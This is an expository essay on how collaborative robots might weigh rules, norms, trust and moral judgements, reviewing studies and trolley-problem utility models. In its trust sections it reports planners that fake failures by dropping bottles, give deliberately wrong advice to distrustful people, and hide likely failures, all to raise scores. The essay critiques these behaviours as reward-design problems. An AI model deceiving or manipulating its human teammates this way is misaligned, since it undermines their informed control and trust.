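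The robot therefore needs a ranking of the rules. If the ban comes first, the person stays in pain for as long as the connection is down. If pain relief comes first, the robot may hand out medicine an hour after the last dose. Neither order is acceptable in every case, so the designer has to add conditions about how severe the pain is, how recent the last dose was and how sure the robot is that another would be safe. Scheutz thinks a human carer would also consider how severe the pain was and whether they could later justify breaking the rule.

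Whether ranking the options brings utilities back depends on how much the robot knows about their results. If each option has one certain result, the robot needs only their order. The designer could label three options 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, and the robot would make the same choice.

When outcomes are uncertain, a rule that limits risk can still imply a trade-off. Suppose the designer lets the robot relieve severe pain when the risk of a serious reaction is one in 1,000, but not when it is one in 100. A robot that maximised expected utility would draw the line in the same place if a serious reaction were somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as the pain, so the designer has set a rough exchange rate without writing it down. The only way to avoid this entirely is to give strict priority to preventing serious reactions, which means forbidding pain relief that carries any risk of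 one, even one in a billion. The standard proof that utilities can represent a person's preferences assumes that some risks are small enough to accept, and strict priority violates this assumption.

Even so, unlike a weighted sum, a constraint limits what can be traded against the person's pain. The hidden exchange rate compares pain only with the risk of a bad reaction. It excludes the robot's battery charge and next job, so no amount of energy saved can be a reason to leave the person in pain.

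Hospitals often prevent this dilemma by having a doctor prescribe pain relief "as needed", with a maximum dose and a minimum time between doses. The care robot could store a similar order for when the connection is down. The limits would still be compromises between relief and risk, but a doctor would have chosen them for this patient and be accountable for them.

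## Using social norms and simulation to protect a working relationship

Scores, constraints and rankings usually apply to one action at a time. Whether Walter asks before picking up one of Oscar's orange balls may hardly matter on one afternoon, but after fifty afternoons Oscar will have a settled view of what Walter is like to work with. Wilson and colleagues sketched two methods that might account for this gradual change, social norms and mental simulation, and suggested combining them with utilities. They implemented neither, but other researchers have built and tested parts of both.

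### Three norms for an idle robot

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a kind of situation. A program can store a norm as an action with trigger conditions, and prioritize that action whenever all the conditions hold. Wilson and colleagues wrote three norms for the football field. The norms differ in some of their conditions, but all three require that Walter has no other task waiting, that it can do the extra job and that nobody else is already doing it.

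| Norm | Further conditions | What Walter does |
|---|---|---|
| Ask permission | Nobody expects Walter to help, and it would be good if Oscar trusted Walter more | Asks, and helps if Oscar agrees |
| Help as a subordinate | Walter ranks below Oscar, and the expected cost of failing at the job is below a set limit | Helps without asking |
| Respect a booking | Another team has booked the field, the present task will overrun, and Walter's help would prevent this | Helps |

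Wilson and colleagues also give the conditions as logical formulas, but two of them contradict the descriptions printed beside them. The formula for being able to do the job is true only when the job requires something Walter lacks, so a robot programmed with it would offer to help only with jobs it cannot do. The formula for finishing in time is true only when Walter would finish after the booking starts.

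Asking takes a little time, but it lets Oscar say more than yes or no. He may want the exercise, or want Walter to handle the orange balls more slowly to avoid scuffing them. He can also give Walter standing permission to help whenever Walter is free. A robot that reliably asks could later take on work where acting without asking would be dangerous. For example, Wilson and colleagues imagine a field where red balls are food and yellow balls turn into poisonous gas when touched.

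The other two norms also affect people's relationships. If Oscar mocks Walter, even as a joke, while the robot is helping him as a subordinate, the people watching may find it unpleasant. The booking norm is flexible because its purpose is to avoid delaying the next team. If that team is late, Walter can leave Oscar to finish his own work until the players start to arrive.

The first two norms can conflict in ordinary situations. Walter is idle, ranks below Oscar and can pick up a ball without risk, so it should help at once under the second norm but ask before helping under the first. The conflict disappears if people expect subordinates to help, because the first norm then does not apply. But the original question about Walter was whether people expect this of a robot. Wilson and colleagues do not rank the norms, so a designer would have to rank them or add conditions.

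They also acknowledge that a norm can hide the assumptions behind it. Asking permission is usually considerate, but a robot that stops to ask during a toxic spill could put people in danger. A program that stores only the conditions that trigger a norm doesn't record why the norm exists, so it cannot detect when that reason no longer applies.

### Do people want help they did not request?

*Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways for a robot to decide when to help. In the study, 18 people arranged objects on a food tray with a two-armed robot. In one condition, the robot helped only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it waited until the person seemed stuck, which the program inferred from a delay in the next expected step. In the third, it did any step it could without getting in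 the person's way.

Thirteen participants liked the proactive robot best, four preferred to request help, and one preferred the robot that waited for trouble before helping, which some participants called "lazy" or "hesitant". Tasks took longer when people had to request help than when the robot was proactive. When people controlled the robot, they had it do about half of the steps, roughly the same share the proactive robot did on its own. *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration* likewise reports that users preferred a robot that decided when to help over one they had to instruct, although they were more afraid of the first.

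In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) gave 18 participants a harder task, building a seven-layer tower of coloured bricks from memory with one brick for each layer out of reach. Each person worked once alone, once with a small wheeled robot that helped on request, and once with the same robot helping proactively. The proactive robot fetched the distant bricks and announced mistakes by flashing red and saying "Error". An operator at a nearby desk controlled it throughout, but participants believed it was acting by itself.

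People finished fastest when they worked alone, because they did not have to wait for the robot. Even so, 67 per cent liked proactive help best, 28 per cent preferred help on request, and only one person preferred to work alone. Almost nobody felt they were competing with the robot. In the football field example, by contrast, the worry was that help would save time but hurt Oscar's feelings.

Arreghini and colleagues' result largely agrees with Baraglia's 2016 study, although they present it as a partial departure. They say most people in that study wanted to control when the robot stepped in. Participants did prefer having that control to working with a robot that waited for trouble, but most of them ranked the proactive robot first.

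A robot that waits to be asked for help may wait too long. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to assemble a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm, and hid one piece. A person outside the room would help anyone who said "NEED HELP". Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask after realising they needed help, and two never asked. In interviews, thirteen said they worried about bothering the helper and seven about being judged.

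Most participants thought it would be easier to ask a robot for help, though San Martin and colleagues did not test a robot helper. Eleven liked the idea of a robot that helped without being asked, but nine worried that it would step in too quickly. Some said an expert would want it to wait longer. Seven preferred hints over full help, and five of them wanted the robot to point to a missing piece instead of fetching it. Walter could similarly point out a stray ball and leave Oscar to collect it.

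These results seem to conflict with those of Harari and Amir. In their study, workers who imagined preparing a presentation found unrequested AI help more threatening than requested help, even if the AI waited for an answer, which raises doubts about the norm of asking permission. The results may differ because of whose work it was. In the tray and tower experiments, the person and the robot shared a task from the start, and little depended on the person's skill. Harari and Amir chose a client presentation because people are likely to think it reflects their competence. Oscar's job is as simple as laying a tray, but the orange balls are his responsibility, and Walter offers help just after Oscar has fallen behind.

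Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose in advance how much initiative an assistant may take. Oscar could decide at the start of the season whether Walter should wait for a request, make suggestions or help freely. An offer of help would then imply nothing about his speed. No one has tested whether this would spare his feelings. None of these studies followed the same people for weeks, as a study of solidarity would need to.

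### Who gets the work and who gets the help

A robot can also affect a team by deciding who does what. Baraglia and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gombolay and colleagues in which people were willing to let a robot make these decisions for the sake of efficiency. But an efficient division of labour can be lopsided. In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), people cleared a table with teams of robots. They rated robots that divided the work both clearly and fairly much higher than robots that only made the division clear. One of the study's definitions of fairness gave the person an equal share of the work, however unevenly the robots split the rest. By that standard, Walter could be unfair to Oscar either by taking most of his balls or by leaving him most of the field.

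A robot that works with several people may also have to divide its help among them. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, studied this with 282 people who played a cooperative version of Tetris in pairs. Thirty times per game, a program chose which player would place the next seven blocks.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. The usual solution is to estimate each player's average score, add a bonus for uncertainty and choose the player with the higher total. Over time, such a program gives the weaker player hardly any turns. Claure and colleagues therefore reserved a minimum share for each player. With a minimum of 25 per cent, the program reserved one turn in every four for each player and assigned the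 other two freely, so the stronger player could get up to 75 per cent of the turns. With a minimum of 33 per cent, the limit was about 67 per cent, and with a minimum of 50 per cent, the players had equal shares.

Weaker players trusted the system more with the 33 per cent minimum than with the 25 per cent minimum. Claure and colleagues had expected fairer divisions to lower the team's score, but they saw no drop, and the median score was higher in the fairer conditions. They also proved a limit on how far the program can fall short of the best choices, but the proof covers only the unreserved turns. It therefore does not rule out a loss from the reserved turns, which might lower the score considerably in a game with a larger gap in skill.

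Unequal help can also damage the relationship between the people who receive it. *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018) reports that when a robot distributed resources unequally, team members had a poorer view of their relationship with each other. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a summary of related experiments, adds that people who received more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates. The timing of unfair actions also affected how judgements of fairness developed. A robot that tracked only how much each person trusted it would miss damage to the relationship between teammates.

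### Responding to an insult

Sometimes a person breaks a norm and the robot has to decide whether to object. If a colleague calls Oscar useless, a rebuke from Walter may protect Oscar's dignity but embarrass the colleague. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, offer a deliberately simple model for choosing a proportionate response. It adds a moral utility and a social utility:

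moral utility = Σ (|actual − believed| − |actual − conveyed|)

social utility = −Σ (importance × face threat)

Both sums cover everyone present, including the offender. "Actual" is how serious the offence is, "believed" is how serious a given observer thinks it is, and "conveyed" is how serious the robot's response makes it seem. Moral utility therefore rises when the robot corrects mistaken beliefs. Face threat, as in Brown and Levinson's formula, is the threat to the offender's public image, and "importance" is how much the offender cares about that observer's opinion. An optional further penalty discourages the robot from misrepresenting the offence.

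Suppose the insult has a seriousness of 6. The colleague thinks it is 2, another worker thinks it is 5 and Oscar thinks it is 6. A blunt rebuke that conveys 6 has a moral utility of 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. If the face threat is 3 and each observer's importance is 0.5, the social utility is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. A mild remark that conveys only 4 and has a face threat of 1 scores −2.5, partly because it makes Oscar and the other worker think the insult was less serious than it was. If silence scores 0, Walter should speak bluntly. Taking the colleague aside would be better still, scoring 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

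Suppose ten spectators also hear the insult and already rate its seriousness at 6. A public rebuke would teach them nothing, but each spectator adds 1.5 to the rebuke's social penalty, so its total falls to −14.5. Under the model, Walter should say nothing unless it can speak to the colleague alone. The larger audience probably makes the insult more humiliating for Oscar, but it also removes the model's reason to defend him. The model counts Oscar only as another observer whose beliefs might need correcting.

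Wen and Williams acknowledge that victims need separate treatment. A rebuke may protect Oscar, or he may resent having a robot speak for him. They also doubt that loss of face grows in proportion to audience size. Some embarrassment might do the offender good, but a robot rewarded for causing it could seek out opportunities to shame people.

### Simulating the afternoon

With mental simulation, a robot works through the possible consequences of its actions before choosing one. In Wilson and colleagues' sketch, Walter can help at once, ask or do nothing. If Walter asks, Oscar may agree, refuse or not answer. If Oscar doesn't answer, Walter asks again. The resulting tree has six end states. Helping at once is fastest, and helping after Oscar agrees is nearly as fast.

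The simulation then adds an event outside the team's control, the arrival of the next team.

| Walter's choice | Next team arrives | Next team's reaction | Oscar's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | On time | Appreciates the clear field | Glad they finished, a little sad not to have done his part alone |
| Helps | Late | Appreciative or indifferent | Thinks the help was unnecessary and regrets it |
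| Does nothing | On time, before Oscar finishes | Annoyed | Embarrassed and guilty |
| Does nothing | Late, after Oscar finishes | Indifferent | Proud, and grateful to Walter |
| Does nothing | Late, but before Oscar finishes | Greatly annoyed | Guilty, and regrets not getting help |

Helping never annoys the next team, but Oscar feels proud only if Walter does nothing and the next team is late enough. The table therefore does not settle what Walter should do. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Walter could follow a norm, such as putting the next team's interests first. They also wrote Oscar's reactions themselves. A working simulator would need a model of Oscar that could predict those reactions, and an error in that model would affect every later step.

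The program simulates long-term effects by starting each run where the last one ended. Suppose Oscar thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Walter will ask before touching his balls. Each afternoon, this estimate moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if Walter asks, or towards 0 if he doesn't. If Walter always asks, the estimate rises to 0.6, then 0.68, and reaches about 0.95 after ten afternoons. If Walter alternates between asking and helping unasked, the estimate ends up swinging between about 0.44 and 0.56. The two patterns take almost the same time, but only the first lets Oscar predict what Walter will do.

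A robot that behaves consistently is predictable, even if it never helps. Wilson and colleagues compare this predictability to that of a dog so well trained that its owner can leave a steak within its reach. But Oscar could be sure that Walter will never help him and dislike working with it for that reason. A simulation that tracked only his expectations would not capture his dislike.

The number of possible futures also grows quickly. If each afternoon can end in six ways and the next team can be on time or late, there are 12 possibilities for one afternoon and about 62 billion for ten afternoons. Unlike a game of chess, a working relationship has no definite final positions to work towards. Wilson and colleagues conclude that an exhaustive search is infeasible and that simulation has to be combined with norms or utilities.

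### Trust as a hidden state

A planner can avoid much of this search if it does not have to track the whole history of the interaction. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) replaces that history with one number, the person's present trust in the robot. The robot cannot observe this number, so the paper uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. The robot keeps a probability for each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does.

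In the experiments, a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass, and scored nothing if the person stepped in.

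Chen and colleagues fitted the model to the choices and trust ratings of 222 online participants. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger drops when it had been high. Including trust in the model only slightly improved its predictions of people's choices, although it added free parameters.

A planner that took account of trust had the robot start with the bottles, where people had little reason to step in, and leave the glass until last. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most. Chen and colleagues compared the two with 201 people online and 20 people beside a real robot, which never dropped anything. With the trust-based planner, people stepped in to save the glass 31 per cent less often online and 71 per cent less often in person, and the teams earned more points. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups,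 so the gain came largely from moving the glass at a better time.

The planner behaved differently when the robot was likely to fail. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass with probability 0.9. They also cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to test whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot inferred that their trust was high and deliberately dropped the bottles to make the person more likely to take over the glass.

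If the robot tries to take the glass, it scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, compared with 0 if the person takes it. Dropping three bottles loses only 0.9 points, so doing so improves the expected score if it raises the chance of the person stepping in by more than about 12 percentage points.

Lowering the person's trust made it more accurate here, which is usually good, but the robot did so by pretending to be clumsy with bottles. The plan works only under Chen and colleagues' assumption that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. They explain that their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can speak could warn the person that it is likely to drop the glass.

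*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a later planner that helps the person and the robot correct their beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. Both performance and trust rose in its experiments, so a robot can influence trust without deception. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) extends a hidden-state model to include the robot's messages after a failure, such as an apology with a promise, explanations of different lengths and a denial.

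However, a robot's words may not fully repair trust after a failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that trust rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a scripted failure. Apologies and other expressions made people feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. A single number for trust cannot represent someone who has forgiven a robot but still doubts its reliability. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own model.

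### Rapport as a means and as an end

Chen's model includes trust in the state but doesn't reward trust itself. The planner builds, uses or destroys trust depending on which earns the team the most points. The same would be true of rapport. If Oscar's good feeling towards Walter matters only because it speeds up later work, Walter should protect it only while enough later work remains.

Suppose asking permission takes one minute and saves 0.2 minutes on every later afternoon, because Oscar spends less time checking on Walter. With 20 afternoons to go, asking saves four minutes, so Walter asks. With four to go, asking saves only 0.8 minutes, so Walter stops asking. Walter never asks a temporary worker who is there for one day. If the designer uses a discount factor of 0.8, all the future savings are worth at most 0.8 minutes, so Walter never asks anyone, however long the season.

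A designer who values rapport for its own sake can add a reward for it. If being consulted is worth more than a minute to Oscar, Walter asks him even on the last afternoon. Walter's choice then no longer depends on later output, but the designer again has to decide how many minutes a considerate act is worth.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) tested such a reward in simulation in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. A robot and a person search 15 sites for threats, and at each one the robot advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. Trust depends on the robot's record and equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), where each correct piece of advice adds 10 to *a* and each mistake adds 20 to *b*. If *a* starts at 100 and *b* at 50, for example, trust starts at 100 / 150, or about 0.67, and one mistake lowers it to 100 / 170, or about 0.59.

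Guo and colleagues first rewarded the robot only for completing the mission quickly and safely. When the robot assumed that distrustful people would do the opposite of what it advised, it deliberately gave them bad advice. It could steer them this way as easily as it could steer people who obeyed, so it had no reason to repair the relationship. When it instead assumed that distrustful people would ignore its advice and use their own judgement, it did not manipulate them.

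They then added a bonus for each piece of advice that turned out to be right. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site, where wrongly wearing or leaving off the gear lost 44 to 49 points, and almost nothing at the last site. The table shows average results when the robot's sensors were accurate and people actually reversed its advice. Mission scores closer to zero are better.

| Trust at the start | Bonus | Trust at the end | Mission score |
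|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | No | 0.60 | −798 |
| 0.67 | Yes | 0.63 | −801 |
| 0.33 | No | 0.22 | −768 |
| 0.33 | Yes | 0.35 | −833 |

The bonus barely lowered the robot's score when trust was already high, but lowered it by 65 points when trust was low, which is when the robot had most to gain from manipulation. At the last site, the robot could still manipulate a distrustful person. Guo and colleagues made the bonus shrink because they wanted trust for its long-term benefits, so even here trust remains mainly a means. A permanent bonus would be closer to valuing trust for its own sake.

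But a robot that values trust for its own sake can also behave badly. When Chen and colleagues had their planner maximise trust instead of points, the robot that was likely to drop the glass reached for it first, because people were most likely to step in at that stage and so less likely to see it fail. The average score was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the planner that maximised points, which had faked failures to lower trust.

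Wilson and colleagues treat the working relationship as something to cultivate, but many of their arguments for solidarity appeal to later benefits, such as a more loyal teammate or a robot that can take on harder jobs. Those arguments support protecting rapport over a long season, but they give Walter little reason to be considerate on its last afternoon with Oscar, when most people would still think it should ask. This is a good reason to give considerate treatment some value of its own. The same reasoning does not extend to Oscar's trust, because Walter could raise that trust by hiding its mistakes.

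*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes keeping people's trust in a robot "good enough" for the task instead of maximising it. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build it, or people can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, the robot should reduce that trust. For a planner, this makes trust a constraint with lower and upper limits, so the robot gains nothing by seeking more trust once it is within them. Webb and Hunt outline a framework but have not tested all of it, and someone still has to set the limits for each task.

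The limits also do not determine how the robot may reach them. A robot could reduce excessive trust by dropping bottles on purpose. It would be more honest to train people before a mission in how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, as Webb and Hunt's framework proposes. They would also have the robot hand over decisions that require a value judgement. If a robot surveying a building finds a civilian who needs help to get out, it should ideally ask a human teammate whether to stop the survey.

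## Matching human moral judgements, and what a match shows

A designer who rewards Walter for considerate treatment still has to decide how many minutes that treatment is worth. One way to base this number on more than the designer's opinion is to adjust it until the program's verdicts match people's moral judgements. Modellers have usually started with runaway trolley dilemmas, because psychologists have collected many judgements about them and few about situations involving a stray football or hurt pride.

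### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, the trolley problem described earlier, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a siding where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you are standing next to a very large man on a bridge over the track. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley and save the five, but he will die. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the consequences are the same in both cases, with one death if you act and five if you don't. Yet people endorse pulling the lever more often than pushing the man.

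A utility function that counts only deaths cannot reproduce this pattern. If it ranks one death above five, it ranks both pulling the lever and pushing the person above doing nothing.

One explanation is the principle of double effect, which holds that a harm that would be wrong as a means to a good effect can be permissible as a side effect, if the good effect is important enough to justify it. In the switch case, the harm is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if nobody were on the siding. In the footbridge case, the harm is a means, because only the man's body can stop the trolley.

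The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference by emotion instead. In his dual-process theory, the thought of pushing someone to their death with one's own hands sets off a fast emotional reaction, which competes with a slower calculation of costs and benefits. John Mikhail, who studies moral judgement as a kind of unconscious grammar, replies that the emotion could result from judging the act wrong. Greene's brain scans don't settle the matter because, as Quinlan and Cohen note, they showed different activity for different scenarios but not for different answers to the same scenario. At least two theories therefore fit the same judgements, and a program that reproduces the judgements may encode the wrong reasons for them.

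### Double effect as a multiplier

Wilson and Scheutz, in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements* (2015), built double effect into a utility calculation. They describe each action as a path through a series of states. Each state contains propositions, such as "one person is dead" or "the trolley hits five people", much like the facts in a planning task. An action's score, which they call its moral expectation, is a sum over the propositions that are true along its path:

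ME(action) = Σ m × u × emp

Here u is a proposition's utility, and m is greater than 1 if the proposition is a means to the goal and 1 otherwise. The factor emp represents empathy and is 1 when empathy plays no part. The action with the higher score counts as more permissible. "Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility, but this formula contains no probabilities because every action has one certain result.

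Wilson and Scheutz ranked 14 propositions by intuition, from five people being alive at the top to five people being dead at the bottom. The numbers in this table follow this ranking but are only illustrative. The table counts each proposition once and leaves out minor ones, such as the trolley moving.

| Proposition | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent throws the switch or pushes | 1 × m | −3 × m | |
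| The man falls | | −4 × m | |
| The trolley hits someone | −5 | −5 × m | −7 |
| Someone dies | −6 | −6 | −30 |
| Someone survives | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 19 + m | 24 − 12m | −31 |

Without the multiplier (m = 1), pushing scores 12 and doing nothing scores −31, so the program would push. Pushing ranks below doing nothing only if 24 − 12m is less than −31, so m must be above about 4.6. With m at 5, pulling the lever scores 24, doing nothing −31 and pushing −36, in line with what most people think.

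However, with any fixed multiplier, the program will push the man if enough people are on the track. Suppose there are six, with life or death still counting for 6 points per person and m at 5. Pushing then scores 30 − 60 = −30 and doing nothing scores −37, so the program pushes. Few people who refuse to push the man to save five would change their minds for a sixth, and someone who thinks it wrong to use a person in this way would reject the idea that any number is enough.

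The modeller also has to decide what counts as a means. In the table, the multiplier m is applied to the push, the fall and the collision but not to the man's death, because the plan needs his body on the track and would work even if he survived. If the modeller counts his death as a means too, m needs to exceed only about 3.4. Wilson and Scheutz labelled the means by hand because the simulation they wanted to use to identify them from causes and effects was still under development.

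They also wrote out the states by hand, which affects the result because their formula adds a proposition's utility again in every state where the proposition holds. Suppose a modeller divides pushing into five moments (before, push, fall, collision and aftermath) and doing nothing into three (before, collision and aftermath). The five people are now alive in every moment of the longer path, which adds 150 points instead of 30. Pushing scores 168 − 12m and doing nothing scores 41, so doing nothing scores higher only if m exceeds about 10.6. If the modeller adds two uneventful moments to the shorter path before the trolley hits the five, the paths have equal lengths and the threshold returns to 4.6. The threshold therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides time, which should not affect how wrong it is to push someone off a bridge.

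### Adding empathy

Double effect cannot explain why people hesitate to pull the lever when the person on the siding is a relative, because the causal structure is the same whoever stands there. Wilson and Scheutz therefore multiplied the utilities of propositions about a person by the agent's empathy for that person:

emp = prosocial motivation × cognitive empathy × emotional empathy

Cognitive empathy means understanding what the other person feels. Everyone on the tracks is presumably afraid, so Wilson and Scheutz set it at −1 for all of them. Emotional empathy means sharing that feeling. It equals 1 + c × genetic relatedness, where c is a constant and relatedness is 0 for a stranger and 0.5 for a child or sibling. Prosocial motivation, the readiness to act out of concern for the person, equals a number ρ greater than 1 for a two-year-old and 1 for everyone else.

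As printed, these definitions contain a sign error. For an adult stranger, empathy comes to 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the stranger's death counts as good. Closer relatives have larger negative values, so the formula would give running over one's own toddler the highest score. Wilson and Scheutz explain in the text that prosocial motivation should be negative to cancel the minus sign of cognitive empathy, so they probably left a minus sign out of the function. Once that is corrected, cognitive empathy no longer affects the result, and the model effectively has two factors.

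With the utilities in the table and m at 5, pulling the lever scores 35 − 11 × emp and doing nothing scores −37 + 6 × emp. The program pulls the lever only if empathy is below about 4.2. If c is 4 and ρ is 2, empathy for an adult sibling is 3, so the program pulls the lever. Empathy for one's own two-year-old is 2 × 3 = 6, so the program lets the five people die.

### How well the model fitted

Wilson and Scheutz first left empathy out and compared their model's scores with the permissibility ratings Mikhail had reported for six trolley scenarios. The correlation was 0.949, where 1 would mean that the scores and ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line. Actions that most people accepted scored higher than doing nothing, and those most people rejected scored lower. In one scenario, 48 per cent of people accepted the action, and its score was very close to that of doing nothing. The model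 fitted less well without the multiplier or with equal utilities.

Wilson and Scheutz tested the empathy factor on data from Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, who had asked people whether they would pull the lever when the person on the siding was 2, 20, 45 or 70 years old and more or less closely related to them. The scores had a correlation of 0.85 with people's answers, accounting for about 72 per cent of the variation. Wilson and Scheutz could have improved the fit by distinguishing more ages, but chose to keep the model simple.

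The last test used a study in which the person on the siding belonged to the participant's own group and the five belonged to a wider group. Participants could also sacrifice themselves to save all six. Wilson and Scheutz represented group membership as emotional empathy, and strong identification with the group as prosocial motivation. Their model ranked the three options in the same order as the participants did, with killing the group member last. They acknowledge that they had no other data on self-sacrifice to check that part of the model. Three options can be ranked in only six ways, so a match in order is also fairly weak evidence.

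### Fourteen utilities and six scenarios

Wilson and colleagues were referring to this model a year later when they called such utilities "often fairly arbitrary". They added that it had no systematic values for acting with empathy or helping someone feel competent, the kind of value Walter would need for Oscar.

The number of free parameters supports this verdict. The model has 15 adjustable numbers, made up of 14 utilities and one multiplier. Choosing a unit of measurement removes one, and Wilson and Scheutz remove another by requiring five deaths to be exactly five times as bad as one. That leaves 13 numbers to account for six ratings. A model with that much freedom can often match the ratings it is given, even if it is wrong about what produced them.

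In their defence, Wilson and Scheutz did not tune these numbers one by one. They describe spacing the utilities evenly, which would leave only the order and the multiplier to choose. But even spacing seems to contradict their rule about deaths. If the mildest bad proposition has a utility of −1 and each step down the list subtracts 1, one death has a utility of −6 and five deaths have −8, whereas the rule requires −30. The illustration above follows the rule, so its utilities are not evenly spaced at the ends of the list.

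They also report that changing the size of the step made no difference to their results, but this was inevitable and so offers no reassurance. If every utility is a multiple of the step, doubling the step doubles every score and leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged.

A better test is to change some utilities and not others. Wilson and Scheutz say that this made no difference either, as long as they kept the order, though changing the order could have a great effect. That cannot be true of all values. If the push, the fall and the collision have utilities of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 instead of −3, −4 and −5, the order is the same, but with m at 5 pushing now scores 18, far above doing nothing. The result therefore depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. The order came from the intuitions of researchers who presumably share most people's reaction to the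 footbridge.

The data on age and kinship provide a harder test, because two new numbers, c and ρ, have to account for up to 16 combinations. But the results don't show that empathy is the cause. Any factor that increases with kinship and is higher for small children, such as a sense of family duty, would fit equally well. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues also found that people spare a romantic partner, who is not normally a relative. The formula for emotional empathy treats a partner as a stranger, so the modeller would have to add another number. Wilson and Scheutz say they need independent evidence that empathy causes the effect.

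They also suggest a test that would answer much of this criticism. A modeller could find the values that explain one person's judgement of the footbridge case, then use them to predict that person's judgement of a different scenario. A successful prediction would be informative because it could have failed.

### Almost any pattern of choices fits some utilities

This problem extends beyond one small model because utilities can describe a very wide range of choices. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem. It assumes, among other things, that a person can compare any two gambles and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the assumptions hold, there is a set of utilities for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

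The theorem derives utilities from preferences, so the utilities cannot be the reason for the preferences. It doesn't show that the person calculates anything. It also doesn't show that the preferences are good, since a cruel person can satisfy the assumptions as well as a kind one.

How much such a description rules out depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose Ana would pull the lever but would not push the man. If outcomes differ only in the number of deaths, no utilities fit her choices, because pulling the lever requires one death to be better than five and refusing to push requires the opposite. But if "one dead, and I pushed him" is a different outcome from "one dead on the siding", her choices maximise utility when the death on the siding has a utility of 3, five deaths 2 and the push 1. An unexpected choice in a third case can be fitted the same way, by giving that case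 its own outcome and utility.

Wilson and Scheutz's model could have failed to fit human judgements, because it gives a collision between the trolley and one person the same utility in every scenario where it occurs. A good fit means more when the modeller allows fewer numbers and more cases have to share them.

Philosophers use a similar method, called consequentializing, to restate whole moral theories. According to *Consequentializing moral theories*, they take whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under a theory and make it relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome. Under the new theory, people should bring about the best outcome, and the verdicts are the same as under the old one.

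The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains why a theory must do more than count broken promises as bad to match common moral judgements. Most people think Abe should not break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is to let Abe rank outcomes differently from a bystander, so that his own broken promise counts for more. A robot designer would face the same problem, because a care robot that minimised the number of humiliations on a ward would humiliate one patient if that stopped two nurses from each humiliating another. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise humiliations by the robot more heavily than those by other people.

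*(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a forum post about a result by the philosopher Martin Peterson, presents an argument that this flexibility favours consequentialism. According to this argument, consequentialists can account for rights and duties, while theories of rights and duties cannot account for the importance of consequences. But the encyclopedia describes how a Kantian can account for consequences too. The Kantian can say that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, then add that an act shows proper respect only if it maximises happiness. The resulting theory agrees with utilitarianism in every case, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that utilitarians are Kantians.

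Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that if every moral theory could be restated in this way, the instruction to maximise the good would mean only that right acts are right. He thinks some theories can't be, such as one that allows for dilemmas in which every option is wrong. A maximiser always has at least one option that is no worse than the rest, so it can never reproduce that verdict. Scheutz's care robot, which had to choose between giving medicine without permission and leaving someone in pain, might be in such a dilemma. A robot that maximised a utility function would choose one of the two, and nothing in the function would mark that choice as wrong.

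Schroeder argues in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that two theories may explain their verdicts differently even when the verdicts are the same. He cites Frances Kamm's view that people are inviolable, meaning that they have a status that makes it wrong to treat them in certain ways and that nothing anyone does can raise or lower. A program can penalize each violation, but this is not the same as valuing the status, and Schroeder warns decision theorists and economists to be careful with models that blur the difference. Dignity, understood as equal human worth, is a status of this kind. A robot with a large penalty for insults might treat Oscar exactly as someone who respected him would, but the penalty would not be why insulting him is wrong.

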